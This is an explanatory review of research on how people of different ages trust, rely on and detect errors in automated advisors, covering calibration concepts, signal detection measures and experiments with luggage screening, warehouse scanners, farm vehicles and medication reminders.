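# Age and trust in automated advisors: reliance, error detection, persuasion and age-based safeguards

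## What does it mean to trust an automated advisor the right amount?

An automated advisor is a system that gives a person a warning, recommendation or answer and leaves the person to act on it. Examples include smoke alarms, medication reminders, route planners and chatbots. A car that brakes by itself has a higher degree of automation, which is the engineering term for how much of a task a system does, from displaying information to choosing and acting.

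Research on how people treat automated advisors developed around cockpits, ships and control rooms. Some of it compares age groups to see whether a retired person, a student and a child given the same advice will follow, check and reject it equally often. The results matter to anyone designing a pill reminder for eighty-year-olds, and to chatbot companies, which have to decide whether an assistant should behave differently depending on a user's estimated age.

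People can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who did not take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The usual names for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too heavily, so that monitoring lapses or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate what they can without much thought for the person who has to run the result. Abuse matters here because a user who ignores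 an alarm may be reacting sensibly to bad design.

### Trust is an attitude, and the rest is behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to use the system. That intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, but often they don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Someone else may distrust a system but use it because there is no alternative.

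Alarm researchers use three words for the behaviour itself: compliance, reliance and dependence. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) explains them with a blind-spot warning in a car. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, as when a driver starts to change lanes without checking the mirrors, hears the warning and moves back. Reliance, in the narrow sense, is not acting because the system is silent, as when the driver hears no warning and completes the lane change without looking. Dependence covers both, as a measure of overall use. Studies of decision aids and chatbots use "reliance" more loosely, for following a system's advice at all, so the intended sense needs to be stated wherever the difference matters.

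Separating compliance from reliance is useful because alarms make two kinds of error. A false alarm gives the driver a reason to ignore alerts, and a miss gives the driver a reason to keep looking when the system is quiet. Early theory held that false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which extra misses did reduce only reliance, but extra false alarms reduced both. A low dependence score can therefore result from different kinds of error.

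Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for observing behavior. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had online participants judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, see an automated recommendation, and then give a final answer. For half of the 80 people in the analysis, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct over 300 trials. For the other half, it deteriorated from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust on a sliding scale every ten trials. Dependence was the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, while dependence drifted up with the improving aid and down with the deteriorating one. The evidence for this drift comes from comparing the groups, since neither group's own trend was statistically significant.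 The gap between reported trust and behavior may also vary with age. Bailey and Leon (2019) pooled studies of trust in general in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, and found that older adults reported more trust than young adults in response to neutral cues but did not behave more trustingly.

### Calibration, and why an alarm and a silence deserve different treatment

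Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or use of it, matches the system's reliability. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so a person who trusts a good system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

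An automated advisor's outputs can deserve different levels of trust, as an invented example shows. A scanner inspects 1,000 items, of which 100 are threats. It sounds an alarm for 80% of the threats and 10% of the harmless items, giving 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only about 47% of its alarms are correct. It stays silent for the other 830 items, of which 810 are harmless, so its silence is correct about 98% of the time. Overall, the scanner classifies 89% of items correctly, and someone who knew only that figure would trust its alarms too much and its silences slightly too little.

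How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common threats are. If only 10 items in the 1,000 were threats, the same scanner would produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 7% of the time. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with few false alarms per harmless event will give mostly false warnings. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how common the threat is.

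Whether a person should heed an alarm depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ignoring a real threat is ten times as bad as checking a harmless item, heeding an alarm is worthwhile whenever its chance of being right exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. When 47% of alarms are right, a well-calibrated person should therefore heed all of them, rather than 47% of them, while knowing that more than half will be false. When only 7% are right, the person should heed none unless some other clue is available.

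When an automated advisor gives no warning, its user may be complacent, which means checking too little on a system that usually works. *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, by Ho, Kiff and colleagues, describes how a user learns to trust a system that performs well, turns to other things, and then misses its occasional errors. Whether the user checks too little depends on how often the system misses a threat and how bad a miss is compared with a needless inspection. About 2.4% of the items the scanner doesn't flag contain a threat. Never inspecting those items is a reasonable way to save effort if a miss is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, but complacent if it is a hundred times as bad.

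Questionnaires don't reliably identify complacent people. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the aid's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

### Telling good advice from bad

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A person can do both and still have a reasonable overall acceptance rate. In a second invented example, an advisor is right 80% of the time. Ana accepts 90% of its correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, which is 78% of its advice overall. Ben also accepts 78% overall, but he accepts correct and wrong advice at the same rate.

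| Out of 100 pieces of advice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 62.4 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 8 | 17.6 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 6 | 15.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 4.4 |

Ana and Ben both accept 78 of 100 pieces of advice, close to the advisor's 80% reliability, so both look almost perfectly calibrated on a crude overall measure. Yet Ana responds correctly to 86 pieces and Ben to about 67. Ben would do better to accept all the advice, which would raise his count to 80.

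Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from work on radar, separates the two things that acceptance rates mix together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells good advice from bad. Response bias is how willing the person is to say yes in general. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a hit means accepting right advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice, Ana's d' is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. Ben's two rates are equal, so the d' is 0.

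Carla has the same sensitivity (d') as Ana but is more inclined to accept advice. She accepts 97% of right advice, which at that d' means she also accepts about 53% of wrong advice. A study that reported only over-reliance would make Carla look far more gullible than Ana, though Carla responds correctly to 87 pieces of advice in 100. Whether her habit is good depends, as with the scanner, on how much harm bad advice does.

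The formula also applies to machines. The scanner's d' is about 2.1, and its designers can move the alarm threshold (which Mayer and colleagues call the criterion) without improving the sensor. If they lowered the threshold until the alarm caught 95% of threats, it would also go off for roughly 32% of harmless items. With 100 threats in 1,000 items, only a quarter of the alarms would then be correct.

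If one age group accepts more wrong advice than another, its members may be worse at spotting errors, or they may be biased toward accepting advice. The distinction matters because the two problems call for different safeguards. Showing people the evidence behind a recommendation might help with poor detection. A general warning to be careful mostly shifts bias, so people would reject some good advice along with the bad.

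So far, experiments on AI advice only partly reflect this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they measured in some way whether people's reliance was appropriate. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the user agrees with the AI. Ana and Ben would have identical scores on this measure.

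Agreement is also a weak measure because the user may have reached the same answer alone. Most of the experiments therefore record a first answer, show the advice, and let the participant revise. This allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

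### Why comparing age groups does not isolate ageing

Much of the evidence on age comes from experiments that compare university students with volunteers in their late sixties or seventies. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, list several, including experiments on groups with average ages of 19 and 71, 18 and 72, and 24 and 66. Such experiments can show that the groups differ, but not how 45-year-olds would respond or whether growing older caused the difference.

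*Two-Year Follow-Up Study of the Relationship Between Brain Structure and Cognitive Control* distinguishes an age effect, a difference between people of different ages at one time, from an ageing effect, a change within people over time. A single round of testing mixes ageing with survival and with cohort effects, which are differences that come from when people were born and what technology they grew up with. Survival matters because people who reach 75 healthy enough to visit a laboratory are not a random sample of their generation. *Face perception across the adult lifespan* notes that generations also differ in schooling, nutrition and health care.

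Following the same people for years helps separate the effects of aging from differences between generations. Northwestern University's *trust increases with age and well being* (2015) describes a study that tracked 1,230 people in the United States and found that they became more trusting as they aged, which a fixed difference between generations could not produce. The study concerned trust in people, not machines. The increase may also reflect changes during those years that affected people of all ages. *Mental health over the life course* explains that an ordinary regression cannot estimate separate effects for age, birth year and date of testing, because any two determine the third.

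A one-off survey cannot separate the effects of age and birth year, because anyone who was 70 in 2026 was born around 1956. Cohn and colleagues surveyed 1,485 American adults about a simulated chatbot and tested whether age in years or generation better predicted their answers. Generation better predicted how trustworthy people rated the chatbot, while age in years better predicted how competent they rated it. These results help show whether ratings change gradually with age or in steps between generations. They cannot identify the cause, because the generations in such a survey are just age divided into four bands. The researchers also did not measure each person's experience with technology, which might explain either pattern.

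Age groups in a study can also differ in how they were recruited and tested. Mayer and colleagues tested 60 students with an average age of 20.5, who received course credit, and 60 older volunteers from the Atlanta area with an average age of 70.7, who received $30. On one of the two tasks, matching package labels, students had 7 seconds to respond and earned 10 points for a correct answer, while older participants had 10.5 seconds and earned 15 points. The researchers set the time limits after trial runs, and the extra time is defensible because without it the experiment might have measured little besides speed. But *Transparent Meta-Analysis*, a review of research on remembering to do things later, objects to this sort of adjustment because making a task easier for older people artificially shrinks the age difference, as does recruiting unusually able older volunteers.

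The effects of ageing are still real. For mental abilities such as processing speed, *Face perception across the adult lifespan* cites evidence that people within one cohort vary almost as much as people from different cohorts. It also cites "quasi-longitudinal" studies, which reduce the practice effects of repeated testing and find nearly the same age trends as one-off comparisons. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* makes a similar point about standard intelligence tests.

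Trust in machines is a harder case because people of different generations first encountered those machines at different ages. Ho and colleagues suggested that changes in memory and attention, as well as less familiarity with computers, could explain the errors they saw among older users. A meta-analysis of 144 samples, cited in *Remotely seeing is believing*, found that acceptance of technology declined only modestly with age, and that perceived ease of use accounted for much of the decline. If familiarity explains much of the age difference, results from seventy-year-olds in 2003 may not apply to people who turned seventy in 2026, many of whom had used computers at work for decades.

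## Do older adults rely on automated aids more than younger adults do?

Older adults have used an aid much more than students did in some experiments and less in others. There are few such experiments. Pak, Rovira and colleagues, in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, cite a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir in which only eight of 127 studies of trust in automation looked at ageing.

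### Luggage and engine gauges: older adults used the aid less

In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* (McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003), 45 younger and 45 older adults screened simulated X-rays of luggage, some alone and others with an automated aid. The aid flagged 90% of the bags that contained a target and 25% of those that didn't. It improved sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart, only among the younger adults, but the two age groups rated it as equally reliable.

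McCarley and colleagues took this as a sign that older screeners underused the aid's recommendations, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The aid's own sensitivity (d') works out at about 1.96, so a screener who copied it blindly would score the same. A screener who scored 1.5 alone could in theory reach about 2.5 by combining the aid's advice well with their own judgment, provided that their mistakes were independent of the aid's. If the older screeners were worse than the aid on their own and no better with it, they missed much of the benefit it offered. But a screener who was already as good as the aid could copy it on a random half of the bags and show no improvement. Unchanged sensitivity can therefore mean that people ignored the advice or that they followed it on the wrong occasions.

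*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding that people in general, not only older adults, get less out of automated aids than is statistically possible.

Johnson (2004), in *Type of automation failure*, tested younger and older adults on a flight simulation in which they watched a radar screen and a set of engine gauges. As Mayer and colleagues describe the set-up, an aid that was 80% reliable helped with the gauges, and its errors were mostly false alarms, mostly misses or an even mix, depending on the group. Older adults depended on the aid less than younger adults did, but Johnson found no age difference in reported trust. The mix of errors made no significant difference to dependence within either age group, although false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. In both experiments, older people thought as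 well of the aid as younger people did but apparently used it less.

### Traffic warnings and trucks: older adults trusted or used the aid more

Some early evidence in the other direction comes from two experiments with in-car systems, described by Ho and colleagues. In one, a system warned of upcoming traffic events, and older drivers were more likely than younger ones to trust the warnings. In the other, drivers at a fork in the road had to pick the less congested branch with help from a system whose reliability varied, and older drivers again trusted the system more. Ho and colleagues report both results as differences in trust.

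In a third driving experiment, participants counted objects in a road video while monitoring gauges, with an aid that was 100%, 80% or 60% reliable. Older people's trust ratings changed more than younger people's when reliability dropped from 80% to 60%.

The strongest behavioural evidence that older adults use aids more heavily comes from the label-matching experiment by Mayer and colleagues, which was set in an imaginary warehouse and had 60 people in each age group. While matching labels, participants had to send off trucks as soon as they were full. An automated scanner announced when a truck was full. Participants could check for themselves by holding down a key, which hid the label task while they looked. The scanner was 90% reliable for the first 120 trucks and 60% reliable for the last 40, and nobody told participants about the change. Its errors were all false alarms for half of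 each age group and all misses for the other half.

Over the first 40 trucks, dependence averaged about 73% among older people and 45% among students. Mayer and colleagues analysed the age groups separately, so they did not test this gap. A rough calculation from their published means and standard deviations gives a gap of between five and six standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

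Dependence on the scanner combines compliance, which means acting on its alerts, and reliance, which here means leaving it alone when it is silent. Compliance averaged 75% among older people and 58% among students. Reliance averaged 31% among students. Mayer and colleagues give no average for older people's reliance, but the students' dependence score is the mean of their compliance and reliance. If the same holds for the older group, their reliance was about 71%, and most of the age gap in dependence came from older people's greater readiness to carry on with the labels while the scanner was silent.

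Whether that was a mistake depends on which scanner they had. People who sent off a part-empty truck lost 200 points and missed out on the 100 points for a full one. With a false alarm on one truck in ten, checking before acting on an alert saved about 30 points on average. Given the points each age group earned per label, checking was worthwhile unless it left a student with three fewer labels or an older person with two fewer. People whose scanner made only false alarms should have checked when it gave an alert but not when it was silent, while people whose scanner made only misses should have done the reverse.

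By that standard, the older group did better than the students when alerts were always correct. Older people complied 87% of the time and students 68%, so the students often checked unnecessarily. When alerts could be false, the figures were 63% and 47%, and the students' extra checking was worthwhile. Participants had to work out which kind of scanner they had, and the two age groups learned at a similar pace. Between the first and third blocks of trucks, compliance with the scanner that gave false alarms fell by 13 percentage points among older people and 12 among students. When that scanner's reliability then dropped to 60%, neither group's compliance fell much further, though looking before acting was now worth about 120 points.

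Mayer and colleagues also varied what people expected of the scanner. Before starting, a third of the participants in each age group read that it was an untested prototype, likely to make some errors. Another third read that it was a proven industry leader that would make none. The rest read that it was very reliable but could make mistakes, along with an explanation of false alarms and misses. Students' dependence in the first block was 41% for the prototype, 58% for the industry leader and 35% for the scanner with explained errors. Older people's dependence was only 5 points lower for the prototype than for the industry leader, but 21 points lower for the scanner with explained errors.

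These comparisons are rough because each group had only 20 people, and the effects of the descriptions had disappeared by the second block. They suggest that calling a system a prototype is a weak warning for older users, and that explaining how it can go wrong works better. Participants who had read the explanation predicted about as good a performance as those who had read about the industry leader, but then depended on the scanner less.

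### How trust varies with the device

Pak and colleagues asked only about trust. Their respondents were 59 students, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 older adults with an average age of 70.5. Each read 16 short stories about someone using an automated aid, such as a blood-pressure cuff, a blind-spot alert or automatic bill payment, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust it. The aid worked in half of the stories and failed in the rest.

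Older adults gave higher trust ratings than students overall, 5.0 against 4.6, but most of the difference came from transportation and consumer electronics. For transportation, the older adults averaged 6.3 and the students 5.0. The two groups were about equally wary of banking and health devices, with averages close to 4. Pak and colleagues suggest that older people may know the limits of health devices because they use them more, while few people of any age understood the newer driving aids well enough to doubt them. Whatever the explanation, studies of car navigation and insulin pumps could reach different conclusions about the same older adults.

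Reliability affected students' trust much more than older adults'. Students rated their trust at 5.6 for devices that worked and 3.5 for devices that failed, while older adults gave ratings of 5.0 and 4.9. Older adults therefore trusted working devices less than students did but failing devices more, so a researcher could find either group more trusting by choosing which stories to use.

The cadets, whose average age was 19.5, were as insensitive to reliability as the older adults, with ratings of 4.5 for working devices and 4.8 for failing ones, so the older adults' ratings may not reflect a failure of calibration in old age. Pak and colleagues connect such insensitivity with complacency, and suggest that military training may teach people to treat equipment as a teammate. Failing memory can't explain the cadets' ratings. The stories are also a weak test of calibration, because each described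 a single episode and one failure is weak evidence of how often a device fails. The working and failing stories featured different devices too, so some of the students' apparent sensitivity to reliability may be a preference for some devices over others.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways. The table shows two of them: what a person had to do to check the system and what the researchers measured.

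| Experiment | How a person could check | Measure | Older adults compared with younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage (McCarley and colleagues) | Look at the X-ray, which was the task anyway | Gain in sensitivity | Smaller gain |
| Engine gauges (Johnson) | Read the gauges while also watching radar | Dependence | Lower |
| Traffic warnings (described by Ho and colleagues) | Drive on and see | Trust | Higher |
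| Trucks (Mayer and colleagues) | Hide the label task and look | Dependence | Higher |
| Stories about devices (Pak and colleagues) | No way to check | Trust | Higher on average, lower for working devices |

**Workload.** Ho and colleagues argue that older people rely on automation more than younger people do only when their workload is high. They cite flight-simulation studies with one or two tasks, which found no age difference in complacency, and a study with three tasks, which did. Ho's own simulation of medication reminders is consistent with this argument, since older people both relied more on the system and reported a higher workload. But Johnson used workload to explain an age difference in the opposite direction. If a heavier workload can either increase or reduce older people's use of an aid, it can't explain the age differences without an account of when to expect each effect.

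An unreliable aid may add to the workload because someone has to watch it, while a reliable one reduces it. That might reconcile the results for Johnson's engine monitor, at 80%, with those for the truck scanner, at 90%. But this explanation fits poorly with the results of McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), who gave younger and older adults an aid that was right only 70% of the time and varied the workload across three levels. Older adults complied with and relied on the aid at fairly high rates at every level. Younger adults complied more under high workload, even when the alert was false.

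This is a problem for the workload account, which predicts that more work should widen the age gap. Instead, the younger group became more like the older one. The easiest level may already have stretched the older participants so much that harder levels had no further effect on them. Testing this explanation would require a task easy enough to leave older people with attention to spare, and evidence from other tasks offers it little support. *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments*, a dissertation on office-style work, reports that automation reduced workload and that age made no difference to the effect. Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, found no significant age difference in complacency on a targeting task.

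**Type of error.** Frequent false alarms might put off older people more than younger people, and the luggage aid flagged a quarter of the harmless bags. The truck experiment offers weak support for this. Dependence was lower with false alarms than with misses, by 19 points among older people and 10 among students, but with 30 people in each cell, the difference between the age groups could easily be chance. The type of error can't explain why Johnson's results conflict with those of Mayer and colleagues, because older people depended on the truck scanner more than students did with either kind of error, and Johnson tried both kinds and a mixture.

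People tend to do a job themselves when they trust their own skill more than the machine, according to process control research that Pak and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues add that people who notice their memory or attention slipping may lose confidence and hand the supervisory role to the computer. If so, older people should rely on an aid in tasks that feel unfamiliar and ignore it in tasks they think they can do. Matching barcode-like patterns against the clock while trucks fill up out of sight is certainly unfamiliar, but searching a picture of a suitcase may seem like something anyone can do, even to people who do it badly. This explanation is reasonable, but Mayer and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about trust and expectations, not about confidence in their own checking, so their results can't test it.

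The difficulty of checking the system's advice fits more of the results than the other explanations do. People at the warehouse had to leave one task to inspect a truck, and drivers at a fork could not see the congestion ahead. In both cases, older people used or trusted the system more than younger people did. Luggage screeners had the evidence on the screen, and there older people benefited less from the system than younger people did.

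The same check may also take an older person longer. Older participants in the truck experiment generally needed more time to match a label. If they also need more time to look into a truck and find their place again, then a 70-year-old will check less often than a student who is equally willing to trade time for accuracy. The older person will then seem more dependent on the scanner without being more credulous.

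Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) studied how younger and older adults responded to what they stood to lose by relying on a decision aid. Pak and colleagues cite the study as finding that people rely less on automation when its errors have serious consequences, and use this to explain why students and older adults were both wary of health devices. Even if both groups respond to those consequences, they may not respond equally strongly. The effort of checking an aid's advice also explains the luggage result less well than it first appears to, because visual search slows with age and inspecting a cluttered X-ray takes effort at any age. It is the best available explanation for why these experiments disagree, but it is still a guess.

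The findings conflict partly because some studies measured attitudes and others measured behaviour. The driver studies and the device stories measured attitudes, and both suggest that older people are more trusting. In the luggage and engine experiments, older and younger people had similar opinions of the aid but apparently used it differently, so a questionnaire would have missed the difference. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, however, contrasts laboratory findings of over-trust among older adults with surveys in which older people had more negative opinions of self-driving cars than younger people did. In the office-work dissertation, younger adults also had a more favourable view of automation, though people of all ages performed about equally well.

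Measures of attitude and behaviour can give different results, because someone can dislike the idea of a self-driving car and still stop checking a truck scanner after ten minutes. But the choice of measure cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Johnson's study and the one by Mayer and colleagues both measured behaviour in two-task simulations at the same university and got opposite results.

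### Which older adults?

The older adults in these experiments were born well before the people now turning 65. Mayer and colleagues' older volunteers were born around 1938 and Pak and colleagues' older respondents around 1945. Any of McCarley and colleagues' participants who were at least 65 when the study was published in 2003 were born by 1938. A person who turned 65 in 2026 was born in 1961. That person was about 20 when IBM released its first personal computer in 1981, while Mayer and colleagues' typical older volunteer was about 43.

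The younger comparison group has also changed. The students in the truck experiment were born around 1988, so they were approaching 40 by 2026, and today's students grew up with smartphones. Bender (2025), writing about pilot training, cites research describing Generation Z as more dependent on technology than Millennials or Generation X, and predicts, without measuring it, that such habits will affect how future pilots rely on cockpit automation. If the prediction holds outside aviation, a repeat of the truck experiment could find an age gap much smaller than 28 points, or find that students rely on the aid more than older adults do, without any change in how minds age.

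## Are older adults less likely to notice when an aid is wrong, and why?

How much older people rely on aids doesn't show how well they detect errors, because someone can use an aid heavily and still catch most of its mistakes. Older adults did worse than younger adults in a simulated medication task and in a demanding flight simulation. In two later experiments that gave older adults extra time for each decision, they did about as well as younger adults.

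### Wrong doses and missed faults

The medication task comes from Geoffrey Ho's doctoral research, which Ho and colleagues summarise. A computer told younger and older participants which simulated medications to take, when to take them and how much. Older participants trusted the computer more and were more likely to miss a dose when it failed to remind them and to take the wrong dose when it recommended one. These errors were most common when the computer was highly reliable, but they were also frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

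The wrong doses are better evidence of over-reliance than the missed ones. A person who misses a dose may have been waiting for the reminder or may just have forgotten. Telling these apart would require a comparison group that managed the same medications without the aid. Even a wrong dose doesn't prove that the person failed to notice the error, because someone can suspect a mistake and still take the dose, thinking the computer is probably right.

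Older participants monitored the computer no less than younger ones did, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. Ho and colleagues explain this with an older idea that people watching instruments have to look again because their memory of a reading fades. Someone whose memory fades faster will look more often without knowing any more at a given moment. If so, the number of checks is a poor measure of how well a person is checking.

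The flight simulation was an experiment by Vincenzi and Mouloua (1999), which Ho and colleagues also describe. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel, and were also supposed to supervise an automated system that monitored for faults. When the automation was highly reliable, both age groups became worse at catching its failures, and older adults were worse than younger ones.

Ho and colleagues' argument about workload rests on this three-task result, since experiments with one or two tasks found no age difference. A handful of experiments is limited support for that argument, and Vincenzi and Mouloua's older participants did not rate their workload higher than the younger participants did, which fits it poorly. People may be overloaded without reporting it, but then testing the explanation requires another measure of load. Without one, the explanation can be made to fit any result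 after the fact.

### Too much checking on a simulated farm

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) tested 60 students and 60 older adults (average age about 70) on a simulated harvester. For an hour, participants kept the vehicle on course while an automated system monitored for deer. They could look outside by holding down a key, but could not steer while they looked. The system was right in 95.4% of the 240 fifteen-second periods and wrong in the other 11. For half of each age group, ten of the errors were false alarms, and for the other half ten were misses.

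As with the truck scanner, a system whose errors were mostly misses was worth checking mainly when it was silent. When the errors came throughout the hour, students began acting on this system's alerts without looking after the first 30 minutes or so. Older adults did not, and at least 80% of them were still checking the alerts in the last half hour. They did adapt to silence much as the students did, looking out more often when a system tended to miss deer than when it tended to give false alarms.

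The older group's slowness to adjust therefore took the form of extra caution, the opposite of complacency. This caution had only a small penalty. Participants lost an acre for every 15 seconds off course, the same as for a collision, so an average look of 0.87 seconds lost them at most about 0.06 acres. Checking all 51 alerts from the system that mostly missed deer would have lost at most three acres and saved one, by exposing its single false alarm. With the other system, ten of the 60 alerts were false, so checking every one was clearly worthwhile.

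Sanchez suggests that older people dislike the risk of relying on a system they know can be wrong. Their habit of checking alerts doesn't have to come from age-related decline, because 20 young adults with experience driving farm vehicles also checked alerts more than the students did.

The older group checked alerts more than the students did, but were still worse at avoiding obstacles. They also rated the system higher on trust and reliability, so anyone judging by a questionnaire alone would have expected them to check less.

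### How an error could get past someone

Ho and colleagues offer a model of why older people might miss errors. To take an invented example, a woman is cooking when her pill reminder tells her to take two tablets, but her prescription is for one. She notices the conflict immediately if she remembers the prescription, but otherwise the instruction doesn't look wrong and she can discover the error only by checking.

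To check the reminder while she is cooking, she has to find the bottle, read the label and perhaps work out whether her doctor changed the dose. In the model, this extra work can make using the automation less efficient than doing without it. The busier she is, the more tempting it is to follow the reminder without checking, which usually works. If she takes the two tablets and feels fine, she has no reason to trust the reminder less. Finding the mistake later will help her only if she keeps some sense of how often the reminder is wrong, which Ho and colleagues think older people do less well.

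A 2003 test by Honeywell, where Ho and colleagues worked, illustrates the role of memory. The company installed a monitoring and reminder system in the homes of 11 older people. The system telephoned them only if they appeared to have forgotten a dose, and they disliked the calls intensely. Several found that they could prevent a call by opening the pill container on time without taking the pill. One of them also used the system's report to remember whether she had taken her medication. The report would count a dose she had only pretended to take, and if she had forgotten pretending, she would have nothing to check the report against.

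In the same trial, a user made the opposite error and thought the system had failed when it was working as designed. She had taken a pill half an hour early, one minute outside the period the system allowed, and then received a reminder to take it. People who don't know how a system works can see faults that aren't there as well as miss real ones. Most participants kept checking the system's reports daily for months, though nobody required them to.

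The evidence that older people take shortcuts is less direct. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Sun (2003) in which people sold goods at a simulated yard sale. Older participants more often chose a strategy that didn't require comparing each offer with earlier ones. That may reflect a preference for easier decisions, but the experiment didn't involve advice from a machine. The harvester results also count against a general tendency to take shortcuts, since the older adults there kept doing extra work that the students had dropped.

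The main evidence that older adults track errors poorly is an experiment by Maule and Sanford (1980). Participants had to find faults on three machines, which produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. A meter showed when there was a fault but not which machine had it, so the best strategy was to check the machine with the most faults first. Younger adults learned to look there more often, but older adults did not.

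Other results point the opposite way. In the driving-video experiment with gauges, older people's trust responded more than younger people's to a drop in the aid's reliability, and Sanchez reports that their estimates of its reliability did too. Older people on the simulated harvester also judged the system less reliable when its errors all came in the second half of the hour, while students gave similar estimates whenever the errors came. The number of errors was the same, so the older adults seem to have given more weight to recent events. This is a different weakness from failing to notice errors, and it could lead someone to abandon a good reminder system after one bad afternoon or trust a poor one again after a good week.

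### Is working memory the cause?

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it over a few seconds or minutes, declines with age, so it is an obvious possible cause of missed errors. One way to test this is to vary how much of a task the aid does. An aid that does more leaves the user less to hold in mind, but when it fails, the user has to take back a task they have stopped following. As a result, an aid that does more helps more when it is right and harms performance more when it is wrong, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect. If weak working memory makes recovery harder, the failures of these aids should harm older people's performance more than younger people's.

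*The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) describes a 2016 experiment by Pak and colleagues. Older adults did better with more automation when the aid was right, and more automation did not make its failures more harmful. Those with better working memory outperformed the others when the aid was right, but everyone did poorly when it was wrong. This does not fit well with the working-memory explanation, which predicts that good memory should matter most when there is an error to catch.

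Leidheiser compared 40 younger and 42 older adults on a similar task. Participants had to use a map to choose the friendly unit and enemy unit that were closest together, while also watching for a radio call sign. An aid that was right on 80% of trials either listed the distance for each of the nine possible pairs or recommended the three best pairs. The table shows how often participants chose the correct pair.

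| Aid | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| All distances, aid right | 63% | 62% |
| All distances, aid wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Three best pairs, aid right | 80% | 73% |
| Three best pairs, aid wrong | 44% | 44% |

Leidheiser took it as a sign of complacency when people were much less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. With the full list, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points in both age groups. With the recommendations, it fell by 36 points among younger adults and 29 among older adults. None of the age differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and the scores don't suggest that older adults were more gullible.

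The older adults had considerably worse working memory, averaging 23 out of 75 on a test of remembering letters while doing sums, compared with 38 for the younger group. Among older adults, these scores accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy with the full list and 11% with the recommendations, but they did not predict complacency in either age group. Better working memory seems to have helped older people do the task without helping them resist the aid's mistakes in particular.

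Textor changed the setting to a taxi company, in case military maps had confused civilians, and added an aid that gave a single recommendation. The 43 younger and 40 older adults in the analysis had to match the closest taxi and customer. There were three pairs to match in the easier condition and six in the harder one, and the aid was again right on 80% of trials. Age made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever the degree of automation and whether or not the aid was right. In the easier condition, the two age groups together showed a lumberjack effect:

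| Aid | Accuracy when right | Accuracy when wrong | Overall, if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered list of distances | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Three best matches | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| Single best match | 88% | 64% | 83% |

The overall figures, which are weighted averages of Textor's results, show that the aid whose failures did the most harm was still the most useful. If accuracy in each situation stayed the same, the single recommendation would beat the three recommendations whenever it was right more than about 53% of the time. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it would be a bad way to choose a medication reminder if a wrong dose is far more dangerous than a late one.

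The lumberjack effect did not appear in the harder condition, which counts against the idea that people become complacent because they are busy. Textor suspects that six pairs made the task too hard for the aid to make much difference.

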